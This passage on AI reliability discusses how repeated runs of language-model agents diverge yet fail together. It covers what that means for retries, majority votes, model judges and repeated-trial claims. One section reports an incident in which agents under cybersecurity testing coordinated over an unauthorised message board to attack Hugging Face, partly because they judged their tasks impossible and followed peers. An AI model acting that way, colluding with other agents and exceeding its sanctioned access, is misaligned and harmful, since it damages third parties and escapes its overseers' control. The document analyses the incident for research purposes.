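Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how quickly repeated runs of the same task diverge. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with automated tests that check each solution. The models were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further as a coding agent; and Mistral's Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds (the programs that carry out an agent's commands and return the results) and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend. Ten runs per task in each of these 12 configurations gave 60,000 runs.

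In the simpler scaffold, two runs of DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1 typically differed by the fifth token. At temperature zero, where small rounding differences can still change a token, the median point at which runs first differed was the 56th token. For Qwen3-32B, the median was the ninth token at its recommended temperature and the 32nd at zero. Lowering the temperature therefore only delayed the split, and the runs continue for many steps after it.

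Two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero show how an early difference can change the outcome. The task was to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The first then proposed to search for the relevant class, and the second proposed to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, saw more of the code and succeeded.

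Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but one run on each side of the split is too few to tell how much the 94th token mattered. The first run might have failed because of a later draw that had nothing to do with its search. Measuring the token's effect would require continuing many runs from each side and comparing the two values of p(h).

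Runs can differ in their text and still do much the same thing. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models do each of 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. One such task was finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. The sequences of tools in two runs had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, had a similarity of 0.69. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

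When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a tendency to diverge early than it seems, because even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge.

Yagubyan also found that 90.2% of runs were correct in the model-task combinations with the most consistent tool sequences, compared with 61.2% in the rest. Consistency in the details had no clear relationship with success, which suggests that many differences in detail were harmless. But the combinations also differed in difficulty, and the grading required each run to use certain tools, so the scoring may have created part of the link between similar tool sequences and success.

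### Whether an early turn decides the outcome

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) argues that runs go wrong gradually. If early choices usually decided the outcome, copies that branched after the first few steps would nearly always succeed or fail together. Lee analysed results from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times, using software such as Google Calendar and the online shop system WooCommerce. In 515 of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

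Lee defined each task's canonical path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's overlap with the path is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. Successful runs had an overlap 0.06 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. There was no statistically clear gap halfway through the runs, but a small one appeared three quarters of the way through and was larger by the end. A tool call outside the path raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 18.1%.

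These results fit gradual drift, but they don't rule out decisive early mistakes. The measure records only tool names. In the Django example, both runs called the same tool with different search commands, so their overlap would have been identical at that point. A late gap could also arise because an agent that is already failing tries unusual tools to recover. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both its tools and its success. Agents also called the same tool again after about 47% of tool errors, which may explain part of the clustering of calls outside the path.

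Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-overlap third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it covers only tasks on which the same model had both succeeded and failed. Someone using an agent doesn't know in advance which tasks these are. In 65% of all combinations, all three runs failed, so many restarts would probably fail too.

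### How much of the failure agents still share

Bjarnason and colleagues' runs nearly always diverged early, but they often had the same outcome. If every task had the same success rate and runs were independent, five runs would almost always include a success and rarely all succeed. The measured results at the recommended temperatures were very different:

| | One run succeeds (pass@1) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | All five succeed (pass^5) |
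|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview, if every task were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Devstral-2, if every task were equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

The DeepSWE-preview figures come from R2E-Gym, the more elaborate scaffold, which the model's developers had also used to train it. The Devstral-2 figures come from the simpler scaffold.

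These results also put limits on ρ. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five runs have mixed outcomes, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview. On a task with failure probability p, the chance of mixed outcomes is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5v(1 − v), where v = p(1 − p)

Since v can't exceed 1/4, this chance is between 3.75v and 5v. The mean of v is the sampling variance, so it must be between 0.374/5 and 0.374/3.75, or 0.075 and 0.100. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. DeepSWE-preview's ρ is therefore between 0.56 and 0.67, and after one failure, the probability that a second run also fails is between 85% and 89%. For Devstral-2, the same calculation gives a ρ between 0.69 and 0.77 and a probability between 80% and 85%.

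Repeated runs sometimes ended differently even at temperature zero. The largest improvement from one run to five occurred at that setting, when Devstral-2 worked in R2E-Gym. A single run succeeded 35.4% of the time, and at least one of five runs succeeded about 60% of the time, an improvement of 24.9 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym and from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler scaffold. Devstral-2's success rate hardly changed, but its recommended temperature was only 0.2.

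As with reworded prompts, most of the variation on individual tasks did not show in the overall scores. Across ten runs of the whole benchmark, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

Lee's counts show a similar pattern across many more models. All three runs succeeded in 12.5% of the combinations and all three failed in 65.0%. The counts imply an average failure rate of 76% and a 90% chance that a second run fails if the first did. Some of that increase arises because the data pool strong and weak models, so a failure is also evidence that the model is weak. For a single typical model, the chance of a second failure after a first would probably be closer to that model's average failure rate.

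### Direct measurements with 64 runs

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated ρ on two sets of questions, GAIA and FRAMES, with 64 runs per question for most models. GAIA has three levels of difficulty and requires several steps of reasoning, web searches and calculation. FRAMES requires combining facts from several documents.

On GAIA's three levels, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. The abstract's upper value for FRAMES, 0.71, is from GPT-4o without web search. The table covers two models, both with web search, and shows some of these results with the repeat-failure probabilities calculated from them.

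| Model and questions | Average failure rate, q | ρ | Second run fails, given that the first failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 1 | 77.3% | 0.56 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 93.4% | 0.30 | 95% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 37.7% | 0.77 | 86% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 55.8% | 0.63 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 36.5% | 0.74 | 83% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 22.7% | 0.50 | 61% |

On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o failed so often that a retry after a failure would fail 95% of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues found a ρ of 0.30 there and describe it as a sign of unpredictable behaviour that makes single runs unreliable, but the only unpredictable thing is which run will contain one of the rare successes. GPT-5 on FRAMES has a higher ρ, but a retry after a failure there is about eight times as likely to succeed.

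Some details of the method could shift these figures. The researchers counted a run as a failure if it took longer than 120 seconds, which would raise ρ if the same long questions always ran out of time and lower it if a slow connection caused timeouts at random. Another language model judged the answers. They used only 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, so the values for that set are imprecise. Their formula doesn't subtract the noise from having few runs, so their estimate for GPT-4o on GAIA level 3 fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. With 64 runs, the remaining error is small.

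Most of these values of ρ are similar to those for single-answer programming problems, where Zhou and colleagues found a median of 0.74. Much of the dependence between copies evidently remains despite drift during a run. But the two studies used different tasks, models and temperatures, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of drift.

A closer comparison comes from within FRAMES, where GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.71 when it answered from memory and 0.74 when it could search the web. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 64% with search, but the correlation didn't noticeably fall. Searching can let runs diverge, but it also gives them all the same missing facts. The version with search was a separate release of the model, so search may not be the only difference.

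### Whether longer runs share less of their failure

Hägele and colleagues, who found that errors were less consistent on questions that needed longer reasoning, also studied agents. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini 30 times on each task in SWE-bench Verified and recorded which of the task's automated tests each solution passed. They split the error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part.

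For tests that a solution either passes or fails, the inconsistent share of the error has a simple relationship to the repeat-failure probability. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p be the failure probability on one test. The perfect result is 1, so the squared error of a run is 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes, which averages p. The average result is 1 − p, and its squared distance from 1 is p². That is the consistent part. What remains, p − p² = p(1 − p), is the inconsistent part. Averaged over tests,

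inconsistent share = (mean of p(1 − p)) / (mean of p) = 1 − (mean of p²)/q

The last fraction is P(both fail)/q, the repeat-failure probability. Therefore

inconsistent share = 1 − P(second run fails, given that the first failed) = (1 − q)(1 − ρ)

Hägele and colleagues found that this share was higher on tasks that took more actions. So if one run fails a test on a longer task, another run is more likely to pass it than on a shorter task. If the longer tasks also had a higher failure rate q, as the questions with longer reasoning did, ρ must have been lower on them, because a higher q alone would have reduced the share.

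These results concern single tests, but a solution normally succeeds only if it passes all of a task's tests. Suppose a task has two tests, and every run fails exactly one of them, chosen at random. Each test has a repeat-failure probability of 50%, so half of the error is inconsistent. Yet every run fails the task, so retrying never helps. Errors on single tests can therefore become less consistent over longer runs without making whole-task failures more independent.

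Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each task at the median number of actions. The two groups had similar scores, but the longer runs had a much larger inconsistent share. Because the comparison is within each task, differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this. However, the number of actions depends on the run's random choices. A run may take more actions because it has gone off course, in which case its length is a result of the inconsistency rather than the cause.

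Inconsistency grew when reasoning happened to run long, but a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistent share on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models with larger budgets may correct more of their own mistakes. They did not test why inconsistency grows with length, but they point out that random errors tend to accumulate over a sequence of actions unless something corrects them.

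The formula doesn't apply to their main results on GPQA and MMLU, which use a different measure of error, based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Those results also reflect the changes in worked examples mentioned earlier, with ten sets per question and three samples per set.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* raised one problem that doesn't apply to pass/fail tests: a model can spread its errors over several wrong answers. But the inconsistent share still depends on the failure rate, q. If failures are independent (ρ = 0), the share is 1 − q, so it rises as a model improves even though ρ stays at zero.

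### What copies keep in common

A file of project instructions might tell coding agents to use a command that no longer exists. Every copy reads that line in every run, so it is part of x, like the rest of the starting input. The mistake may raise p(x) on many tasks at once, and repeating the runs with the same file will not show how the agent would do without it.

The scaffold can affect an agent's success rate as much as the model does. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in Bjarnason and colleagues' study with a simpler scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. Copies that run in the same scaffold share any difficulties it creates. Running one copy in each scaffold could make their failures less alike, but only if the two scaffolds cause difficulties on different tasks. The average scores don't show whether they do.

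Other shared conditions change over time. If a search service goes down for an hour, the outage affects every copy that needs the service during that hour. Copies can also cause the problem themselves, because fifty agents launched together may exceed a request limit that one agent would never reach. Spreading the runs over time reduces this kind of dependence, but giving each copy a new random seed doesn't.

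Shared memory creates a stronger link, because one copy's random choices can affect what another copy reads. Suppose a copy working alone fails a task 20% of the time, and the first copy leaves a note of its conclusions for a second. If the first copy succeeds, its note is right, and the second fails only 5% of the time. If the first copy fails, its note is wrong, and the second fails 70% of the time. Overall, the second copy fails 18% of the time (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70), slightly less often than it would alone. But both copies fail 14% of the time, compared with 4% for two copies that never communicate.

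The two copies in this example are dependent even though the task is fixed, which can't happen when copies share only their weights and starting input. Dependence can also make joint failure less likely. If a failed run leaves an accurate warning that its approach didn't work, the next copy might fail only 10% of the time after reading it. Both would then fail in 2% of cases, half as often as without the warning. The effect of shared notes therefore depends on whether the agent can tell that it has failed.

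### Copies that exchange messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents, which OpenAI had intended to work in isolation, coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, which draws on the reports by METR and OpenAI, states that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

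These numbers are compatible with two explanations. The agents may each have been inclined to join because they had the same or similar training and were in similar situations. Or a few agents may have started, and their messages persuaded or directed the rest.

Shivam reports that many of the agents believed their assigned tasks were impossible, and SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that a few of the tasks were, in one case because OpenAI's staff had forgotten to upload a necessary file. Agents that face the same impossible task may look for the same way around it without communicating, just as copies fail together on the same hard question.

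Messages also appear to have reached many of the agents. METR's investigators estimated that one agent wrote about 10% of the assignments posted on the board while it was active. In a sample of 30 runs, nine had received work traceable to that agent. This shows how instructions spread, but not what the nine would have done without them. SC Media quotes one agent's recorded reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it," which gives both the impossible task and the peers' behavior as reasons.

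The count of 700 isn't enough to tell whether the agents decided independently or mostly followed one another. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, the expected count would be about 700, and repetitions of the incident would usually produce counts within about 35 of that. If the agents mostly followed one another, the average could still be 700, but some repetitions might involve hardly any agents and others nearly all of them. A single incident provides only one count, so it can't show how much the count would vary between repetitions.

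The 1,200 agents were also a selected group, because all of them had found the board and used it. Agents that never did so might have been less inclined to join an attack, so the 58% figure doesn't apply to all the agents under test. The agents also weren't all copies of one model. SC Media reports that agents running different models and working on different tasks had access to the board, so some of the differences in their behaviour may come from their weights or tasks.

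A controlled comparison would be needed to separate the agents' shared disposition from their influence on one another. Investigators could give the same agents the same tasks in a secure simulation, with and without access to one another's messages. They could also take an agent's history from just before it joined, make a copy without the other agents' messages, and continue many runs from both versions. Shared disposition would explain most of the behaviour if about as many runs joined without the messages, but if far fewer did, the messages would have caused much of it.

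## What retries, votes and self-checks by copies can catch

Developers often use copies of a model to catch each other's mistakes. They rerun a failed request, take the most common of several answers, or ask one copy whether another's answer is right. How well this works depends on how p(x) varies across inputs and on whether copies that fail together also give the same answer.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

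When a question has one right answer and two copies give different answers, comparing them shows that at least one is wrong. The comparison can't detect the error if both copies give the same wrong answer.

He and Yu (2026) draw this distinction in *The Honest Quorum Problem* for groups of AI validators that vote on changes to a computer system. If enough validators endorse the same invalid change, it goes through. If their mistakes scatter, no invalid change gets enough votes, but valid ones may not either. He and Yu call these coherent and dispersive faults. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how common each kind is.

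Suppose the possible wrong answers to input x have probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to p(x). Two copies both fail with probability p(x)², but

P(both give the same wrong answer) = w₁² + w₂² + …

In the earlier example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 70% of the time, "Sydney" 25% and "Melbourne" 5%. Two copies are both wrong 9% of the time. They give the same wrong answer 6.5% of the time, nearly always "Sydney", and different wrong answers 2.5% of the time. Comparing their answers therefore misses more than two thirds of the cases in which both are wrong.

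Agreement between the two copies is still useful evidence here. They agree 55.5% of the time, and when they do, they are right 88% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer. But if the model's probabilities for "Canberra" and "Sydney" were swapped, a single answer would be right 25% of the time, and an answer both copies agreed on only 11% of the time. Agreement favours the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

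A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so copies that get it wrong always agree. On open-ended tasks, copies can be wrong in different ways, but it can be hard to tell whether two long answers differ in substance.

### How much a retry helps

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and has a ρ of 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems. After one failure, a second run fails with probability 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.90, or about 77%. If the user notices every failure and retries once, the failure rate drops from 10% to 7.7%. If the runs failed independently across inputs, it would drop to 1%.

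The benefit of further retries depends on how p(x) is distributed. If it follows a beta distribution, which Wang found to be roughly true for several benchmarks, a third run fails 87% of the time after two failures, and ten runs all fail on 4.4% of inputs. But the same q and ρ fit a model that always fails on 7.6% of inputs and fails 2.6% of the time on the rest. For that model, ten runs all fail on 7.6% of inputs, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first retry.

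These figures assume that something detects the failure. Suppose a checker rejects a share d of failed answers and a share f of correct ones, and the user accepts whatever the second run produces after a rejection. The retry repairs the answer if the first run fails and the second succeeds. It spoils the answer if the first run succeeds and the second fails. Both sequences have the same probability, the mean of p(x)(1 − p(x)), so

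reduction in failure rate = (d − f) × mean of p(x)(1 − p(x))

A perfect checker reduces the average failure rate by the sampling variance, which is 0.0234 in this example, or about 2.3 percentage points. A checker that rejects half of the failures and 5% of the correct answers reduces it by about 1.1 points. Rerunning requests at random, without a checker, doesn't change the failure rate on average because it spoils as many answers as it fixes.

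The formula also assumes that the checker is equally accurate on every input. A checker that mostly catches failures on easy inputs would do better, because a second run is likely to succeed on them. One that mostly catches failures on inputs the model always fails would trigger many useless retries, but the user could still use its flags to decide which tasks to give to a person.

The best checks don't depend on the model's own judgement. For example, a developer can run a program's tests, and an airline can look up whether a reservation exists. When no such check exists, people often have copies of the model vote.

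### How voting changes the error

On a two-way question, a majority vote is wrong if more than half of the copies are wrong. The copies fail independently on any given input, so the binomial distribution gives the probability. With three votes,

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the failure probability on that input. The table shows the result for two inputs, and for a stream of work in which half of the inputs are of each type.

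| Number of votes | Error where p(x) = 0.3 | Error where p(x) = 0.6 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% | 43.2% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 75.3% | 41.6% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 98% | 49% |

As the number of votes grows, the chance of error approaches 0 on inputs where p(x) is below one half and 1 on inputs where it is above. On the mixed stream, eleven votes do slightly better than one, but 101 votes do worse. The easier inputs improve first, and after that extra votes mainly make mistakes on the harder inputs more likely. A developer who tested only three and eleven votes might wrongly conclude that more votes always help.

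As the number of votes grows, the overall error rate approaches the share of inputs whose failure probability p(x) is above one half. Even a model that is right 90% of the time may have many such inputs. The mixed model described earlier always fails on 5% of inputs and fails 5.26% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of three reduces its error from 10% to 5.8%, and no number of votes can reduce it below 5%. If every input had a 10% failure probability, three votes would reduce the error to 2.8%.

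Retries with a reliable checker can succeed where votes fail. If the error probability p(x) is 0.6, five independent runs include at least one right answer for the checker to accept 92.2% of the time. A majority vote among the same five runs is wrong 68% of the time.

A large vote will usually pick the model's most common answer to the input, so when a question has many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With many votes, the right answer is almost certain to come first. With only three votes, and ties broken at random, it wins 47% of the time. But if one wrong answer had a probability of 45%, it would beat a right answer at 40% given enough votes.

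### Ten judgments that are worth fewer than two

Developers often use this kind of voting when a language model grades other models' work, because a single verdict can vary from run to run. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured how much the extra verdicts add. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether proposed answers to reasoning questions matched the reference answers. Each model rated 250 items ten times with each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 52,500 ratings across the seven models.

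Of the 250 items, 150 came from a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On these, the correlation ρ between two ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. By the formula for the effective number of runs, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Collecting more ratings would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is at most two for these items. Across all the items and prompts, including a harder set, this limit was never above 3.13.

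The correlation also makes a judge's agreement with itself a poor guide to its accuracy. A standard statistical method estimates error rates from repeated ratings when the true labels are unknown. It assumes that ratings of one item are independent once its true label is fixed, so it treats ten identical ratings as very strong evidence. Zhang and Martinez tested the method against human labels on 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, and it underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42.

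They then added a parameter for the correlation. On the balanced set, the new method's 95% intervals for the share of right answers and the rate at which the judge accepted wrong ones contained the true value 90% of the time. This correction generally needs at least five ratings per item. It can't work if a judge always repeats its first verdict, because without any human labels there would be no way to tell a consistently right judge from a consistently wrong one.

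Voting also can't correct for a judge that heavily favours one verdict. With one of the prompts, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, accepted 78.6% of the wrong answers in the balanced set. Zhang and Martinez point out that majority voting recovers the true labels only if the judge is usually right about both correct and incorrect answers.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Some self-checks use disagreement between copies as a warning sign and treat an answer as probably right if the model gives it every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that would pass such a check.

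Researchers asked Qwen and Llama models general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They checked this with a program that counted two answers as the same if each implied the other.

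Tan and colleagues compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. They were therefore wrong less often overall, but a vote or a comparison between copies would miss a larger share of their remaining errors. Tan and colleagues did not test whether this pattern holds for the newest frontier models, which are much more capable.

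They then tested several ways of detecting errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detection method | Score on inconsistent errors | Score on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the meanings of ten samples | 82–92% | 36–54% |
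| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Train a classifier on the model's internal states | 86–96% | 75–86% |

Among the methods that need no training, comparing samples was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but on self-consistent errors it did no better than chance and sometimes worse. This is partly by definition, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for having samples that all agreed. Samples for right answers sometimes vary, so the wrong answers look more reliable. The other two rows are more informative because neither method compares samples. Both also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the model has fewer internal signs of doubt about them. Still, asking the model to review its answer usually did better than chance on these errors, so it can catch some that resampling can't.

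A model can make a self-consistent error even if its probability of failure is below 1. If it gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, there is a 46% chance that 15 samples will all give that answer. The low temperature also makes errors look more consistent, so some of these errors would probably have varied more at a higher temperature. A majority vote would still have picked the wrong answer.

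### A million steps without a mistake

Voting among copies can still work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

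Earlier attempts had asked a model to write out the whole solution, and failed after a few hundred moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each run received the current position, the previous move and a rule for finding the next move. It returned that move and the resulting position, and both went into the input for the next step.

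At each step, the system kept drawing answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the right answer has only one rival, and p is the failure probability of a single run on that step, the probability that the vote picks the wrong answer is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The researchers set k, the required lead, to 3. If a single run fails on one step in a thousand, the vote fails about once in a billion steps. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1%, whereas using one run per step would produce about a thousand mistakes. The required lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Most steps needed only the minimum three votes, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

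The calculation treats every step as equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues use "correlated errors" to mean mistakes on steps with an unusually high p(x), and even one such step can ruin the solution. If p(x) were 0.4 on a single step, the vote would fail there 23% of the time, and if it were 0.6, 77% of the time. The outcome of a long task therefore depends on its worst steps as well as on the average failure rate.

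The system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, then drew another, because in early tests both had been signs that the model was confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones. Very long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they had more effect on how many steps had two wrong votes at the start. If every step had been equally hard, there should have been at most one or two such steps. There were many more when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and discarding these answers reduced the number.

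Before the full attempt, Meyerson and colleagues also ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors, so this result rules out a model that always fails on the same steps. There could still be weaker dependence between runs. If an error had a 20% chance of recurring, the runs would share about two errors on average, and none about one time in seven.

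One step in the full puzzle needed 18 votes. The input listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some runs the model read one list in reverse. It took disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg, even though a smaller disk was on top. In the published samples, one run with this mistake added disk 13 at the start of the list and another added it at the end. The system counted votes as equal only if both the move and the resulting position matched exactly, so these runs counted as votes for different answers. Splitting the votes for the same mistake made it easier for the right answer to win.

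Small steps suited voting because each run had to apply a simple rule to a short input, which kept p(x) low on almost every step. Each step also had exactly one right answer, so correct runs produced matching votes. The vote also removed mistakes before later steps could build on them. If each run had written 10,000 moves, with a 0.1% error rate per move, only about one run in 22,000 would have been entirely correct, and finding even two matching answers would have taken a very large number of attempts.

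Many tasks lack these advantages. The puzzle prompt already contained a strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this from devising a plan, where there may be no single right answer to vote for and the most common answer may be a bad one. They suggest rewording the prompt when a particular input causes trouble, which would help if the wording caused the high p(x). In their preliminary tests, the model itself divided multiplication problems into smaller parts, and voting improved its accuracy there too, but multiplication also has exact answers.

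### Programs with different symptoms and one cause

In software, it can be hard to tell whether two failures are really different. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three prompting styles. They took five samples for each combination at a temperature of 0.6. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

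For 15 problems, they also read about 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. On one problem, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs had the same mistake. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, without examining how the values were arranged. The programs differed in detail, so the same mistake led to several different patterns.

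A vote can catch errors even when they share a cause. If three programs with the same misconception fail on different layouts, the two that are right on each layout can outvote the one that is wrong. The misconception matters more if a copy reviews the code, because a reviewer that also thinks the grid's size is enough to decide the question may approve all 34 programs. Nogueira and colleagues did not test reviewers, so we don't know how often this happens.

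One study simulated majority votes among groups of programs written by language models. It compared each group's gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed tests independently. Groups of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the expected gain, and groups of five achieved 24%. Groups with programs from at least two models achieved 44% at both sizes.

The calculation treats all tests as equally difficult, so part of the missing gain comes from hard tests that many programs fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Programs from the same model could also differ in language and prompting style, as well as in their random draws. Groups that shared a model, language and prompt might have gained even less.

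Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and found a similar concentration of faults. Many of their programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three programming languages.

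Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 of the million tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs had no observed failures, and 10,296 groups contained at least two of these, so their majority was always right on these tests. Among the 7,000 groups without two such programs, voting removed every failure in 1,548, or 22%. In many of the rest, at least two programs shared a fault that voting couldn't correct.

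Each program in this experiment came from a different combination of agent, model and language, so the experiment doesn't measure what sampling alone would achieve. It also counts a vote as failed whenever two programs are wrong, even if their outputs differ. A real system could detect some of those disagreements and stop, which in a missile launch program might be safer than guessing.

### Whether different models do better

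Models with different training may find different inputs hard, which would make their failures less correlated. Tan and colleagues found some evidence of this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. When they added a classifier trained on a second model's internal states, the detection score for self-consistent errors rose from 75–86% to 81–93%.

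Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between two samples from one strong model, and an average of 0.42 between pairs of different models from a group of six with similar accuracy. Combining three different models beat combining three samples from the one model by 2.7 percentage points on average. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems on which the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

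When different models vote, it is important that they are similarly accurate. When Chen combined three models of unequal quality, a majority vote did worse on average than the best model alone, by 2 points on an easier set of questions and 10 points on a harder one. Two weak models can outvote a strong one even if their failures are less correlated. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the most reliable mixed pair of models reached 97%, while the stronger of the two reached 98% alone.

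Large groups of models also fail together. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. No system that chooses one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on these problems. The best single model scored 83.6%, so there was room for improvement, but a system would need to pick the right model for each problem. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four automated methods for choosing a model, and they gained little or nothing over always using the best one.

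Some of the 17 problems that no model solved may have had a faulty reference answer or a grader that misread correct answers. Question format also affects how often every model fails. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, but with four options per question, guessing alone would almost guarantee this. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of language models judge the answers, every model was wrong on ten of them.

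Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together, just as ρ and q don't determine how often three or more copies all fail. A statistical model that matched every pair's joint failure rate as closely as possible predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.3% of the maths problems, but they were all wrong on 5.2%. Finding that rate requires counting the problems that every model gets wrong.

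## What a repeated-trial reliability claim establishes

A company that relies on single runs, without retries or votes, needs evidence that a run nearly always succeeds. A seller might claim that an agent completed its task in 20 out of 20 trials. If trials fail independently with probability p, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance is below 5% when p is above 13.9%, so a tester can be 95% confident that p is no higher than 13.9%.

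What p refers to depends on what changed from one trial to the next.

| What changed between trials | What the 20 successes support |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because of a fixed seed or a stored answer | The 20 trials amount to one run, which only limits p to 95% |
| Random numbers | p is below 13.9% on this exact input |
| Random numbers and wording | p is below 13.9% on this task, averaged over wordings of this kind |
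| Random numbers and context, such as a user's replies | p is below 13.9% on this task, averaged over conditions of this kind |
| Random numbers and task | p is below 13.9% on average over work of this kind |

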